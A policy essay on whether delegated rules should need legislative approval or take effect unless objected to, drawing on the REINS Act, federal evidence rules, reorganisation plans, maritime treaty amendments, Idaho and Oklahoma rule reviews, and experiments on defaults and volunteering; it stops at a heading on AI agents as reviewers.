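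The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, emphasized agencies' expertise in a 2017 report. Agency staff can spend years on a major rule, studying the science and answering public comments, whereas members of Congress have less technical knowledge and many other issues to handle. Supporters can answer that Congress would only accept or reject the rule, not write it. But the House could reject a rule after an hour's debate without giving a reason, while an agency has to justify its decision with evidence. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, warned that lobbyists and campaign donors would gain influence when Congress considered the rule.

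Congress's limited floor time is a problem even if members are well informed. Agencies issued more than 100 major rules in the last part of the Biden presidency. If members used all the time allowed, debating 100 rules would take 200 hours in the Senate and 100 in the House, not counting the votes on old rules. The Congressional Research Service warns that approval procedures can consume a lot of legislative time when the executive makes frequent proposals. Raising the $100 million threshold or letting members approve uncontroversial rules in batches would reduce the load.

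A forced vote cannot get a rule approved when the House and Senate disagree, which is likely when different parties control them. An agency might then be unable to issue any major rule that one party disliked, even if an earlier Congress had ordered it to act by a fixed date.

Whether that is a defect depends largely on whether one thinks the Congress that enacted the statute or the present Congress should be in control. Opponents see a rule as a way of carrying out the will Congress expressed in the statute, so they think one House should not be able to frustrate a law that both Houses passed. Supporters care more about what the present Congress wants, particularly when an agency relies on a decades-old statute. Their argument is strongest for rules that stretch an old statute to cover a problem the enacting Congress never considered and weakest for rules that a recent statute specifically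 requires, but S. 485 treats both kinds alike.

### Is one House's refusal a legislative veto?

Under the REINS Act, one House could stop a major rule by voting against it. Opponents argue that this would bring back the one-House veto that *INS v. Chadha* prohibited. No court has decided the question, because the bill has not become law. The Congressional Research Service sets out the arguments on both sides.

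Defenders reply that Congress would approve a rule by joint resolution, passed by both Houses and sent to the President, as *Chadha* requires. They add that one House's refusal would not change anyone's legal position. If Congress had done nothing, Chadha could have stayed in the country, so the House's vote changed his position. The constitutional defence therefore depends on the REINS Act's default. A rule would have no effect if Congress did nothing, so a vote against it would leave things as they were.

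But opponents consider the distinction between vetoing a rule and refusing to approve it artificial, because a legislature could turn any one-House veto into a refusal to approve by changing the default. Defenders need a further reason to think that an agency has no right to put its rule into force. Some argue that Congress would be entirely withdrawing agencies' power to make major rules. An agency would then only be making a proposal, which either House has always been free to ignore.

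Opponents answer that the bill would not treat major rules as proposals. A major rule would have to wait for Congress to approve it, but the agency would otherwise have to follow the same procedures as for any other rule, and courts might review it in the same way.

Parts of S. 485 support the opponents. Under the bill, approval gives the agency no new authority and leaves every legal challenge to the rule intact, whereas one would expect a proposal enacted by Congress to become a statute. The President's power to put a major rule into force for 90 days also suggests that agencies would keep some of their rule-making power, though defenders could reasonably call this a small, temporary delegation that Congress chose to leave in place.

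The Institute for Policy Integrity raised a related objection about statutes that require an agency to make a rule. If Congress didn't approve the rule, it would in effect repeal the requirement without voting to do so, and courts are reluctant to find implied repeals. This argument seems weaker, since the REINS Act would itself be a law that openly made the earlier requirements subject to approval. The Act could still leave an agency with a legal duty to issue a rule and no way to put one into force.

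The Congressional Research Service suggests that approval procedures are probably legally safer when Congress votes on a true proposal rather than a legal rule. Congress could follow that advice by amending the underlying statutes so that agencies could only recommend major rules. An approved recommendation would then be an Act of Congress, and people could no longer challenge it in court for exceeding the agency's powers. In the UK, Liberty defeated the public order regulations on that ground after both Houses had approved them.

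## What happened where the default was changed

Congress has never enacted the REINS Act, so nobody knows how major federal rules would fare if they needed its approval. But Congress did begin requiring its approval for one set of court rules and for presidents' plans to reorganise the government, and 11 states now require legislative approval for costly rules. Governments that had joined shipping treaties did the opposite, replacing approval with an objection window.

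Comparing one reviewer before and after a switch avoids a problem with the UK record, where ministers and Parliament assign instruments to the two procedures partly by importance. But reviewers usually switch because they are already unhappy with the delegate or because a court has forced them to, and they tend to change several other things at the same time.

### The Federal Rules of Evidence

Since 1934 the US Supreme Court has written procedural rules for the federal courts and sent them to Congress, which can stop them by passing a law before they take effect. Between 1938 and 1967 Congress let the rules of civil, criminal and appellate procedure take effect without significant revisions, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Federal Rules of Evidence*. Rules of evidence, which determine what a court may hear, came next. A committee began drafting them in 1965, published a first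 version in 1969 and revised it repeatedly after public comment.

The Court sent the rules to Congress in February 1973, due to take effect on 1 July. The Senate voted to delay them until the end of the session, which would have left the objection window in place. The House changed the bill to require approval of the rules. The resulting Act of 30 March gave them no effect "except to the extent, and with such amendments" as Congress expressly approved, as quoted in a report published by U.S. Courts.

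Congress then rewrote the rules. The House passed its version in February 1974 and the Senate passed another in November. President Ford signed the compromise on 2 January 1975, and the rules took effect that July, two years late. Congress dropped a rule that would have let judges comment on the evidence to juries, and replaced 13 proposed rules on privilege, which defined nine privileges, with a single rule leaving the subject largely to the courts. Congress kept most of the rest. A White House file held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes the Act as largely codifying what the Court had proposed.

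Congress required approval because many members already objected to the rules, so the new default doesn't explain all this scrutiny. Doctors and journalists wanted privileges that the draft left out, and the Watergate scandal had made the draft's protection of state secrets much harder to defend. Some members also thought that rules of evidence involved policy choices that only Congress could make. The earlier rules had aroused much less opposition, so they don't show what would have happened to these rules under an objection window.

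The default's effect is easiest to see in the privilege rules. According to the Senate report quoted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 501 Commentary*, agreement on specific privileges seemed impossible, and the dispute threatened the whole package of rules. Because the rules needed approval, the disagreement left the existing law of privilege in place. Under the usual objection window, the same disagreement could have allowed the Court's nine privileges to take effect.

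The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, and the Supreme Court had both approved the rules before they reached Congress. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court had acted as a mere "conduit" and lent its authority to rules whose merits it had not weighed. Henry Friendly, a prominent appeals judge, complained that the Judicial Conference had not examined an earlier draft closely enough. Adding approvers does not guarantee that any of them will read the text carefully, particularly if each assumes that another has done so.

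The switch caused some confusion too. While Congress deliberated, some federal judges applied the rules anyway because eight justices had approved them, and others treated Congress's intervention as a rejection.

Congress has since returned most evidence rules to an objection window and kept the approval requirement only for rules on privilege, as FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 2074* shows. In 1973 and 1974, Congress had disagreed with the Court's proposals most over privilege.

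### Presidential reorganisation plans

Presidents' plans to reorganise the government are executive decisions more than rules, but Congress reviewed them under a long series of procedures. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans between 1932 and 1980, and most took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025). That report gives no total for the plans Congress blocked, but the Service's earlier study, *The President's Reorganization Authority* (2001), gives counts for some years.

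| Version of the law | What stopped a plan | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | A vote by either House | Hoover submitted 11 orders |
| 1933 | Only a new law | No count |
| 1939 and 1945 | Votes by both Houses | No count |
| 1949 | A vote by either House | 26 of 35 plans took effect in 1949 and 1950 |
| 1977 | A vote by either House, with a resolution introduced against every plan | All 10 plans took effect |
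| 1984 | Failure of Congress to approve it | No plans submitted |

President Truman's plans succeeded 74% of the time in 1949 and 1950, and President Carter's succeeded every time, although under both Presidents one House could block a plan during the objection window. Truman sent 35 plans in two years, while Carter sent 10 in about four. By Carter's time, Congress had also narrowed what a plan could do, and he could amend a plan during its first 30 days if members raised problems.

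Carter's record also omits proposals that never reached Congress as plans. His administration wanted to create a Department of Natural Resources by renaming the Interior Department and moving other agencies into it. The law barred plans that created new departments, and a Senate committee reported that officials openly doubted that an ordinary bill could pass. The initiative failed, but it is not counted among the 10 plans.

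The 1977 law is unusual because it combined an objection window with something close to a forced vote. Whenever the President sent a plan, the chairs of the responsible House and Senate committees had to introduce a resolution against it. If a committee had not made a recommendation within 45 days, it lost control of the resolution and any member could call for a vote. Congress defeated a resolution against each of Carter's 10 plans. A chamber that votes down a resolution of disapproval has roughly the majority it would need to approve the plan, so these plans would probably have passed under either default.

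In 1984, after *INS v. Chadha* ended the legislative veto, Congress revived the President's power to submit reorganization plans but required approval of each one. A plan could take effect only if both Houses passed a joint resolution and the President signed it, so inaction would defeat it. Congress extended its time to consider each plan from 60 to 90 days and let the President amend a plan during the first 60.

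No President used the approval-required version. It expired on 31 December 1984, and the Senate adjourned the day after passing the bill and did not return until 3 January. Since the President could submit plans only while Congress was in session, Reagan had virtually no chance to send one. The drop from more than 100 plans before the switch to none after it therefore does not show that the approval requirement ended the practice, and with no plans submitted, there is no approval rate to calculate.

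A slightly longer trial would not have helped much. Suppose Congress had approved three plans out of three. There would be a 5% chance of that result even if the true approval rate were only 37%. The plans might also have been unusually easy to approve, because a President testing a new procedure has good reason to start with uncontroversial ones.

Reagan asked Congress to renew the 1984 authority, and Obama asked for a modified version in 2012 so that he could merge six business and trade agencies. A House committee approved a renewal bill in March 2025. All these proposals kept the approval requirement. Presidents evidently think a quick vote with limits on amendment is worth having even if inaction by Congress means rejection, because an ordinary bill also fails if Congress does not act and is not guaranteed such a vote.

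Congress has refused every request. In 2012 the senior Republican on the responsible Senate committee worried that a faster process would weaken Congress's ability to carefully consider and amend reorganisations. She pointed out that Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security through ordinary legislation. An Obama official replied that this had taken a national emergency.

### Maritime safety treaties

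The clearest evidence that a default can matter comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body responsible for shipping treaties. Under early shipping treaties, an amendment took effect only after a set share of the member governments, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. IMO members adopted amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

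Governments seem to have wanted these amendments but not got round to completing the formalities at home. Opposition does not explain the failure, because they put all six sets into a new SOLAS convention in 1974. That convention also needed ratification and did not come into force until May 1980, so rules agreed in 1966 waited about 14 years.

The 1974 convention made silence count as acceptance for most technical rules. Under the text in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, the Maritime Safety Committee adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of the governments present and voting. Governments then normally have two years to object, though the committee can choose another period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect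 six months later for every government that has not objected.

The convention kept the old procedure for its main articles and its first chapter of general provisions, so the votes needed under each default can be compared within one treaty. Suppose it has 90 parties. Under required acceptance, 60 must accept, so an amendment fails if 31 do nothing. Under the objection window, it fails if 31 object. Blocking an amendment takes the same number of governments under both procedures, but only the objection window requires them to act.

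SOLAS is a better test of how counting silence differently affects outcomes than any of the American cases, because little else about blocking a rule changed. When Congress moves from an objection window to an approval requirement, it also removes the President's ability to save a rule with a veto. In SOLAS, the only change to the size of the blocking group was that objectors could also block an amendment through their share of tonnage, which made objections slightly more powerful.

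IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. IMO promotes the new procedure, so it has an interest in reporting short times, but the dates in i-law's list largely support its figure. More than 50 sets of amendments had entered into force by January 2020. Many took between 18 and 25 months from adoption, and a few took just over four years. The list leaves out any amendments that failed, so it cannot show how often governments objected.

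It also cannot show how many governments read what they had silently accepted. There is less reason to worry about this than in the marketplace example, where 160 rules a month go unread. Every party to SOLAS can take part in the committee that adopts an amendment, so governments are reviewing a text they had a chance to negotiate. A government that objects is not bound even if the amendment succeeds, and one that needs more time can exempt itself for a year. But a small country with few maritime officials may still be bound by rules that nobody there has studied.

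### An attempt to bring back required acceptance

In October 2025 the choice of default became part of a dispute about climate policy. IMO members were due to adopt a framework for cutting ships' greenhouse gas emissions through a fuel standard and a charge on emissions. They planned to add it to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, under which silence also counts as acceptance for most amendments. Several countries proposed requiring explicit acceptance instead.

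gCaptain's *IMO delays adoption of global shipping carbon tax by one year* reports that supporters of the framework had won the vote on the draft that April by 63 to 16. Citing its own sources, it attributes the proposal for explicit acceptance to the United States and Saudi Arabia, which both opposed the framework. If the change had succeeded, governments that did nothing would have counted against the framework, even if they had voted for it.

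The change was even more damaging because the draft's deadlines assumed the usual 16-month wait, with monitoring to begin in January 2028. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) warned that under explicit acceptance the framework would probably take effect much later, "if it happened at all", possibly after some of its deadlines had passed. BIMCO is a shipowners' association, and its members want to know when new rules will apply.

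There was also a principled case for the proposal. Some governments doubted that MARPOL should be used to create a fund that would collect large sums from shipowners. SOLAS requires explicit acceptance only for changes to its most basic provisions, and a new international charge is arguably closer to those than to technical standards for lifeboats. Opponents of the fund who expected to lose under the usual procedure also had a tactical reason to make this argument.

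Governments never voted on the question, because the meeting adjourned for a year on a motion from Saudi Arabia. They did not adopt the framework in 2026 either. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that a meeting ending on 4 December instead agreed on the outline of a new text to negotiate the following April, with rules entering into force in 2029. An objection window speeds up rules only after the delegate has adopted them.

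### Idaho's expiring rules

A law can also require approval by making rules expire. In Idaho every administrative rule lapsed on 1 July unless the legislature extended it, so legislators usually ended each session with a "going-home" bill that renewed the whole code for a year (Office of the Governor of Idaho, *Idaho administrative rules republished*, 2019). At the start of 2019 the code had 736 chapters and 8,278 pages, containing at least 72,000 restrictions (Office of the Governor of Idaho, *Governor Little outlines process to keep administrative rules in effect*, 2019). A single vote to renew the code formally approves every rule, but legislators may barely examine any particular one.

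On 11 April 2019 the legislature adjourned without passing the bill. The two chambers disagreed about how to review rules. A new rule could survive with the support of one chamber, and the House wanted to require both. Davlin (2019) noted the irony that legislators seeking more control had given the governor much of it.

Read literally, the default would have ended every rule on 1 July, including those on school vaccinations and electricians' licences. Few people wanted that. Governor Brad Little let some rules expire and had agencies reissue most of them as temporary rules, which could stay in force until the legislature met again. He said he had not asked for this power. State officials thought reissuing the code could cost nearly $400,000, according to Boise State Public Radio (2019).

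In May, Little proposed simplifying or dropping 139 full chapters and parts of 79 others. Ballotpedia's *Idaho legislature repeals entire regulatory code (2019-2020)* puts this at 34% of the code. The 139 full chapters are 19% of the 736 chapters. The remaining 81% matches the share put forward for reauthorisation in KOZE's *Majority of Idaho administrative rules slated to be kept published online*.

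By December the governor claimed to have cut or simplified 75% of the state's rules in a year. That figure overstates what the lapse removed. The same announcement reported a reduction of 1,804 pages, about 22% of the original total, so much of the 75% must have been rewording. Some cuts would probably have happened anyway, because in January 2019, three months before the lapse, Little had ordered agencies to repeal, simplify or justify two rules for each new one.

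The Associated Press' *Idaho governor has unfettered chance to cut state rules* (2019) warned that Governor Little could eliminate rules without public participation or legislative oversight. In practice, agencies held more than 40 public meetings and the governor's office published its list for comment, but these safeguards depended largely on the governor's willingness. Legislators could review the reissued rules in 2020, but an expired rule would not return unless someone acted.

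The lapse led to closer scrutiny. Early in the 2020 session, legislative committees spent weeks reviewing every chapter of the reissued code, as *Governor Little Processes Final Legislation* (2020) describes. The annual renewal bill had never required such a review. But the chambers could not agree on a new procedure, and for a second year they adjourned without authorising the code.

This time the executive prepared in advance. In January the Idaho Division of Financial Management (2020) gave agencies a template for temporary rules that would take effect at the end of the session if legislators neither approved nor rejected the originals. Governor Little used temporary rules to keep fee rules in force. Idaho still formally required legislative approval, but the governor could now keep a fee rule in force if legislators did not act on it.

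Any reviewer that makes existing rules expire risks leaving a gap if it misses the renewal date. If the marketplace board had to renew all its rules every July and missed the date, sellers and buyers would have no rules on refunds. Someone would need emergency power to fill the gap, and whoever held that power would decide which rules survived. The board could reduce the danger by staggering the expiry dates, so that one missed vote affected only a few rules, or by letting unrenewed rules continue for a short fixed period.

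Idaho legislators have since tried to limit the governor's use of temporary rules. By 2026, state law required the legislature to approve new rules but exempted temporary ones. In March of that year, Governor Little signed a bill allowing agencies to readopt an expired temporary rule only in specified emergency conditions, according to Ballotpedia's *Five Republican trifecta states and one with divided government enact bills reducing* (2026).

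### State approval of costly rules

Florida enacted the first state law resembling the REINS Act in 2010. These laws require a cost estimate for a proposed rule, and the legislature's approval if the estimate reaches a set amount. Kentucky, Utah, Wyoming and Oklahoma were among the states that passed such laws in 2025. South Dakota followed in March 2026 and Tennessee in May, bringing the total since 2010 to 11, according to Ballotpedia's *Tennessee Enacts REINS-style bill, the second REINS state in 2026* (2026).

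The amounts vary far more than the similar wording of the laws suggests:

| Law | Cost threshold | Average per year | What the threshold triggers | Outside check on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, 2025 | More than $1 million over five years | $200,000 | A separate vote (every permanent rule needs approval, whatever its cost) | A legislative office reviews it |
| South Dakota, 2026 | $3 million over two years | $1.5 million | The need for approval | A court can decide afresh whether the rule is major |
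| Tennessee, 2026 | $1 million over five years | $200,000 | The need for approval | A legislative committee can request an analysis at $750,000 |

South Dakota has fewer than a million people and Tennessee has more than seven million. A rule therefore needs approval if it costs more than about $1.50 per resident a year in South Dakota, or about three cents in Tennessee. A Tennessee rule that costs 1,000 businesses $200 a year each would reach the limit. Legislators there may have to vote on many more minor rules, which makes them more likely to approve rules without much thought.

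Kansas has already narrowed its requirement, evidently because legislators did not think every rule was worth the time it took to approve. In April 2026 the legislature overrode the governor's veto of a bill that exempts technical amendments and some prison rules from procedures that include legislative ratification. The vote was 89 to 34 in the House and 38 to 1 in the Senate.

Most claims about the effects of these laws come from people who wanted them to pass or fail. Supporters, such as Representative Gerrid Kendrix, a sponsor of Oklahoma's reforms, appeal to accountability, and opponents appeal to expertise, as they do over the federal bill. Neither argument depends on a count of rules. Ballotpedia, which does not campaign for the laws, records their thresholds and the votes on the bills, but these figures do not show how many rules agencies later submitted or abandoned, or how many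 rules legislators ratified.

Those counts would be ambiguous too. Besides the usual explanations for a record without rejections, agencies might be keeping their more controversial rules below the limit.

### Staying below the threshold

An agency that wants to avoid a vote can make a rule cheaper, estimate its cost optimistically or split it in two. Legislators may have expected this, which would explain several provisions in recent laws. Tennessee's committee can ask for an independent analysis of rules costing at least $750,000, a quarter below the threshold for requiring approval. Agencies there must also make a good-faith effort to notify affected trade associations and must consider their responses when estimating the cost. South Dakota lets courts decide for themselves whether a proposed rule is major.

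These provisions suggest that legislators suspected avoidance, but they don't establish that it happened. They would also catch only some of it. Tennessee's lower limit would catch a rule trimmed from $1.1 million to $990,000, but not one split into two rules of $550,000 each. Trade associations can correct an estimate that is too low, but they have an interest in overstating it if they want legislators to reject the rule.

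Researchers could look for avoidance in agencies' cost estimates. Suppose a state's agencies used to propose 10 rules a year costing between $750,000 and $1 million and another 10 costing between $1 million and $1.25 million. If they proposed 16 in the lower range and 4 in the higher range after the law took effect, about six rules a year would probably have moved below the limit. If agencies split rules in two instead, there would be fewer rules above $1 million and more at around $500,000.

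Researchers would have to compare agencies' estimates with what the rules ended up costing to tell real savings from optimistic estimates. An agency that finds a cheaper way to protect drinking water because it fears a vote is giving legislators some of the influence they wanted, while one that merely lowers its estimate has escaped review. Tennessee will require agencies to report their estimated rulemaking costs every year, which should give researchers the first half of that comparison there.

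Agencies might also turn to emergency rules. In Tennessee, an emergency rule needs approval only if it is expected to cost at least $1 million in a year, five times the average annual cost that triggers approval for an ordinary rule. Oklahoma's governor can waive legislative approval during a declared emergency. Such exceptions are hard to avoid when delay could be dangerous, but Idaho's experience suggests that temporary rules can become a routine way to bypass a legislature that does not act.

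### Oklahoma's switch

Oklahoma made the most direct recent change from one default to the other. Under its old law, legislators could approve rules in a package, but if their resolution failed to pass, the governor could declare the rules approved by publishing a notice, so a rule could become permanent without any vote. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Major Administrative Rules Reforms Take Effect in Oklahoma* (2025), Kendrix called this running the government "on autopilot".

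Legislators had been somewhat active under the old default, however. In 2025, the last session before the change, 62 agencies and other state bodies submitted more than 5,600 pages of rules, and the legislature passed six resolutions disapproving particular rules. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Legislature Completes Administrative Rules Process; Major Reform Bills Signed into Law* (2025) describes members spending hours reviewing hundreds of proposals.

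Senate Bill 995, which became law that May, reversed the default for every permanent rule, whatever its cost. A rule now counts as disapproved unless the legislature approves it. A companion law requires separate votes on major rules, so legislators cannot approve an expensive rule as part of a package of minor ones.

Legislators still approved rules in packages in the first session under the new default. LegiScan's *OK HJR1095* (2026) records a resolution that approved rules from general government agencies but excluded some major rule changes proposed by the state's management office. Legislators introduced it on 23 April 2026, and the governor signed it on 20 May. The law required legislators to consider major rules separately, so the exclusion does not necessarily mean that they rejected those changes.

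Approving a package with exceptions may take much the same work as disapproving selected rules. In both cases, a few members and their staff look for rules they dislike, and the rest go through together. The new default matters most when time runs out or the chambers disagree. Before 2025 the governor could rescue the rules in that situation, but now they fail.

Under the new arrangement, if legislators pass a resolution disapproving a rule, the governor can veto it, and the rule takes effect unless they override the veto, according to Ballotpedia's *Oklahoma passes REINS Act, legislative and executive oversight, and judicial nondeference bills* (2025). If they don't vote, the rule fails and the governor has nothing to veto. Legislators who want to block a rule that the governor supports are therefore safer not voting, even though sponsors presented the reforms as a way to make them take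 responsibility for rules.

Even full figures for 2026 would not isolate the effect of the new default, because two other laws could also reduce the number of rules that reach the legislature. One, also from 2025, stops agencies from adopting a proposed rule without the approval of the governor or a cabinet secretary. The other, signed in April 2026, limits agencies to making rules where a statute explicitly lets them. A fall in the share of submitted rules that legislators approve would therefore be more direct evidence of how they were using the new default than a fall in the number submitted.

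## Experiments on defaults, objecting and approving

Experimenters, unlike Oklahoma's legislators, can change one thing at a time, but their settings are very different from a legislature. Most of their subjects decided alone or among strangers, often for a few euros, and didn't have to answer to a party or voters.

### How strongly defaults pull

An approval requirement resembles an opt-in choice, and an objection window an opt-out one. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets comparing opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people. On average, opt-out raised take-up by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the average increase was about 27 percentage points.

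Results varied widely around that average. Opt-out defaults clearly raised take-up in 46 datasets, had no clear effect in ten and lowered it in two. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and probably smaller ones on environmental choices, but these categories explained little of the variation. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how defaults would affect a setting as unusual as the review of delegated rules.

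The average could also be too high if journals prefer to publish positive results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found, if anything, the reverse. They estimated that eight studies with large effects were missing, and adding estimates for them raised the average to 0.80. They advised caution because one of their tests can give misleading results when findings vary this much.

A later correction, applied to a broader set of studies, was much less favourable. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of experiments on nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the category that should include defaults, the effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23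 when only the most precise result from each study was kept. If people would otherwise split evenly on a yes-or-no choice, an effect of 0.12 would shift the split by roughly 6 percentage points, and 0.23 by roughly 11. Both estimates are very uncertain, with plausible values from zero to more than 0.4. They can't simply replace the 2019 figure for defaults, because they cover many kinds of nudge and come from a different set of studies.

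The correction has critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that 91% of the observed effects were positive, and that the models reach an average near zero by assuming that true effects follow a bell curve and that many negative results went unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. Under the models' assumptions, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the positive half of any bell curve has a positive average, and someone choosing a default can't know in advance whether it will work in the intended direction.

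Data Colada, a blog about research methods, rejects both the raw and the corrected averages because the studies behind them are too different to pool. That seems right for anyone designing a review procedure. Some defaults have large effects, but the size of the effect in a new setting has to be measured there.

### Effort, endorsement and ownership

Psychologists offer three main explanations for default effects. Changing the default takes effort, people may read the default as a recommendation, and they may come to treat it as what they already have. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how far each study's design was likely to trigger each mechanism. Defaults that looked more like a recommendation had larger effects, by 0.32 standard deviations for each point on a two-point scale. Defaults that seemed to represent the status quo had effects 0.31 standard deviations larger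 than those that didn't, though this result weakened in a stricter analysis. The effort needed to change the default made no detectable difference.

We can infer little about legislatures from the finding on effort, because the studies hardly varied how hard it was to opt out, and objecting to a rule in a legislature can be very hard. Effort also explains the failure of the early SOLAS amendments, which governments apparently wanted, better than either of the other mechanisms.

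Endorsement could influence a committee, but it would probably divide members by party. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed a default less when they distrusted whoever set it. Government MPs may take a minister's signature as a reason to leave an instrument alone, while opposition MPs may take it as a reason to examine it more closely. Endorsement can also work against the legal default. Under an approval requirement, the draft arrives with a recommendation to approve it, so a member who trusts the drafter and has no time to read it will vote yes.

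The third mechanism, ownership, gives a rule already in force an advantage over a draft. Some direct evidence suggests that politicians are susceptible to it. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The 377 who completed the status quo task stuck to a policy presented as the status quo more than non-politicians did. If the same happens in real reviews, Parliament would be less likely to reject a UK instrument that is already law when it receives it than a draft subject to a standstill, even with an objection window in both cases. But the politicians in the study answered individually, without a whip telling them how to vote.

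Members voting for or against a rule are making a forced choice, with little default left to follow, and the 2019 analysis left out studies that compared defaults only with forced choices. In a committee, a default effect would therefore show up mainly in whether anyone asks for a vote. One determined member can sometimes overcome everyone else's inertia by asking for one, which is impossible when each person decides only for themselves.

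### Whether anyone objects

In the standard equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. Most experiments contradict this prediction.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested groups of 2 to 12 people over 20 rounds. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but cases without a volunteer became rarer. They attribute this to some noise in people's choices. The standard prediction requires each person's chance of volunteering to fall almost to zero as the group grows, but impulses, mistakes or private motives can keep it higher. If each member of a group of 40 independently has at least a 10% chance of acting, the whole group will stay silent no more than 1.5% of the time.

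Kopányi-Peuker ran a larger experiment in which 648 people each made the decision only once. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros. The predictions below come from the standard equilibrium.

| Group size | Volunteers at €5: predicted | Volunteers at €5: actual | Volunteers at €8: predicted | Volunteers at €8: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
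| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

Only 67% of the groups of three had a volunteer at the lower cost of 5 euros, and 41% at the higher cost of 8 euros. Every group of 15 or more had at least one, although the theory predicted that about half would have none at 5 euros and about 80% would have none at 8. Luck helped a little, because if 11% of people volunteer, a group of 15 has no volunteer about 17% of the time, so we might have expected this in one of the six groups facing the higher cost. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, but when a fifth of the members volunteer, a group that large will almost always have at least one volunteer.

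The large groups wasted effort instead. In the largest group facing the 5-euro cost, about 22 people paid when one would have been enough. So when a bad rule is obvious to many users, the marketplace board might have more trouble with duplicate complaints than with silence.

An experiment in which victims can respond to a norm violation is a closer match to objecting. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, recruited 252 students. One player could steal 50 units from each of two or five others, and any victim could pay 25 units to recover everyone's money. The share of victims who paid fell from 47% with two victims to 24% with five, but the thief was caught about as often. If victims acted independently, those rates would mean at least one response in 72% of cases with two victims and 75% with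 five.

In other groups, one victim could respond for 25 units while the rest paid 35. The others mostly left the response to that victim, who acted 88% of the time in groups of two and 73% in groups of five, rising to 84% in the last five rounds. These groups enforced the norm more often than groups in which every victim paid the same. The result is a reason to give one reviewer a clear advantage, such as better access to records, so that everyone knows who is likely to object.

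For the first 15 rounds, a thief who was caught only had to give the money back, much as a delegate might lose only the rule when it is rejected. The experimenters then added a penalty of 60 units, and theft fell substantially. Some of the fall could reflect experience with the game, since the penalty always came second, but the result suggests that a delegate will draft more carefully if it is penalised beyond losing the rule.

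Group size mattered even less in an experiment at an online workplace. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people to rate comments for hate speech. They then asked most of these workers, grouped in teams, to rate 30 more comments. Everyone on a team would earn 90 cents if at least one member agreed. Between 51% and 55% volunteered whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, and about 93% could recall their team's size.

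The extra work was a burden. When workers' pay depended only on their own decision, 68% continued for 90 cents but only 27% continued for nothing. The purpose of the work seems to have outweighed the incentive to free-ride. When the researchers told workers in a further experiment that the extra ratings had no use beyond the bonus, larger teams did produce fewer volunteers per head. Workers who thought a teammate would volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what the model predicts. Users might behave like the hate-speech raters if they regard objecting as a public service, but might not if they regard it as a way to save two dollars.

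All these experiments leave out the hardest part of an objection window, which is noticing a harmful rule. The subjects knew that something needed doing, and the experimenter asked each of them to decide. A marketplace user has to find the rule among 200 others, read it and recognise the harm before facing the volunteer's dilemma.

Deadlines may also lead people to object at the last moment. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues that gave groups of three people two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% succeeded, but roughly two-thirds of those groups did so at the last moment. A board that expected complaints throughout a 30-day window could receive most of them on the final day, with no time to investigate before the rules took effect.

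### Approving under pressure

An approval requirement doesn't depend on anyone volunteering to object, but reviewers may rubber-stamp rules, particularly when they are short of time. White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that defaults matter more when people must decide quickly, and little or not at all when they have longer. An overloaded board might therefore be more likely to choose whatever option looks like the default. If the board approves nearly every draft, that option is probably "approve", whatever the legal effect of silence.

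That is an extrapolation from people making their own choices. To test it, experimenters would give reviewers a set of rules, some with known defects, and randomly vary whether reviewers get 40 rules or 200 in the same number of hours, whether they work under an approval requirement or an objection window, and whether they must write a reason for each decision or just click. The main outcome would be the share of bad rules that got through. The experimenters would also have to count good rules rejected, because reviewers who must justify only their approvals could let fewer bad rules through simply by rejecting more rules overall.

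Such a trial needs many reviewers when bad rules are rare. To detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of bad rules that reviewers catch, the experimenters need about 80 bad rules under each condition. If 5% of rules are bad and each reviewer reads 40, that takes about 40 reviewers per condition, and more if some reviewers are consistently better than others. Making half the rules bad would cut the number to four, but it would also spoil the test, because reviewers who find a defect in every other rule have no reason to stop looking, as they might after approving 30 good rules in a row.

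### AI agents as reviewers

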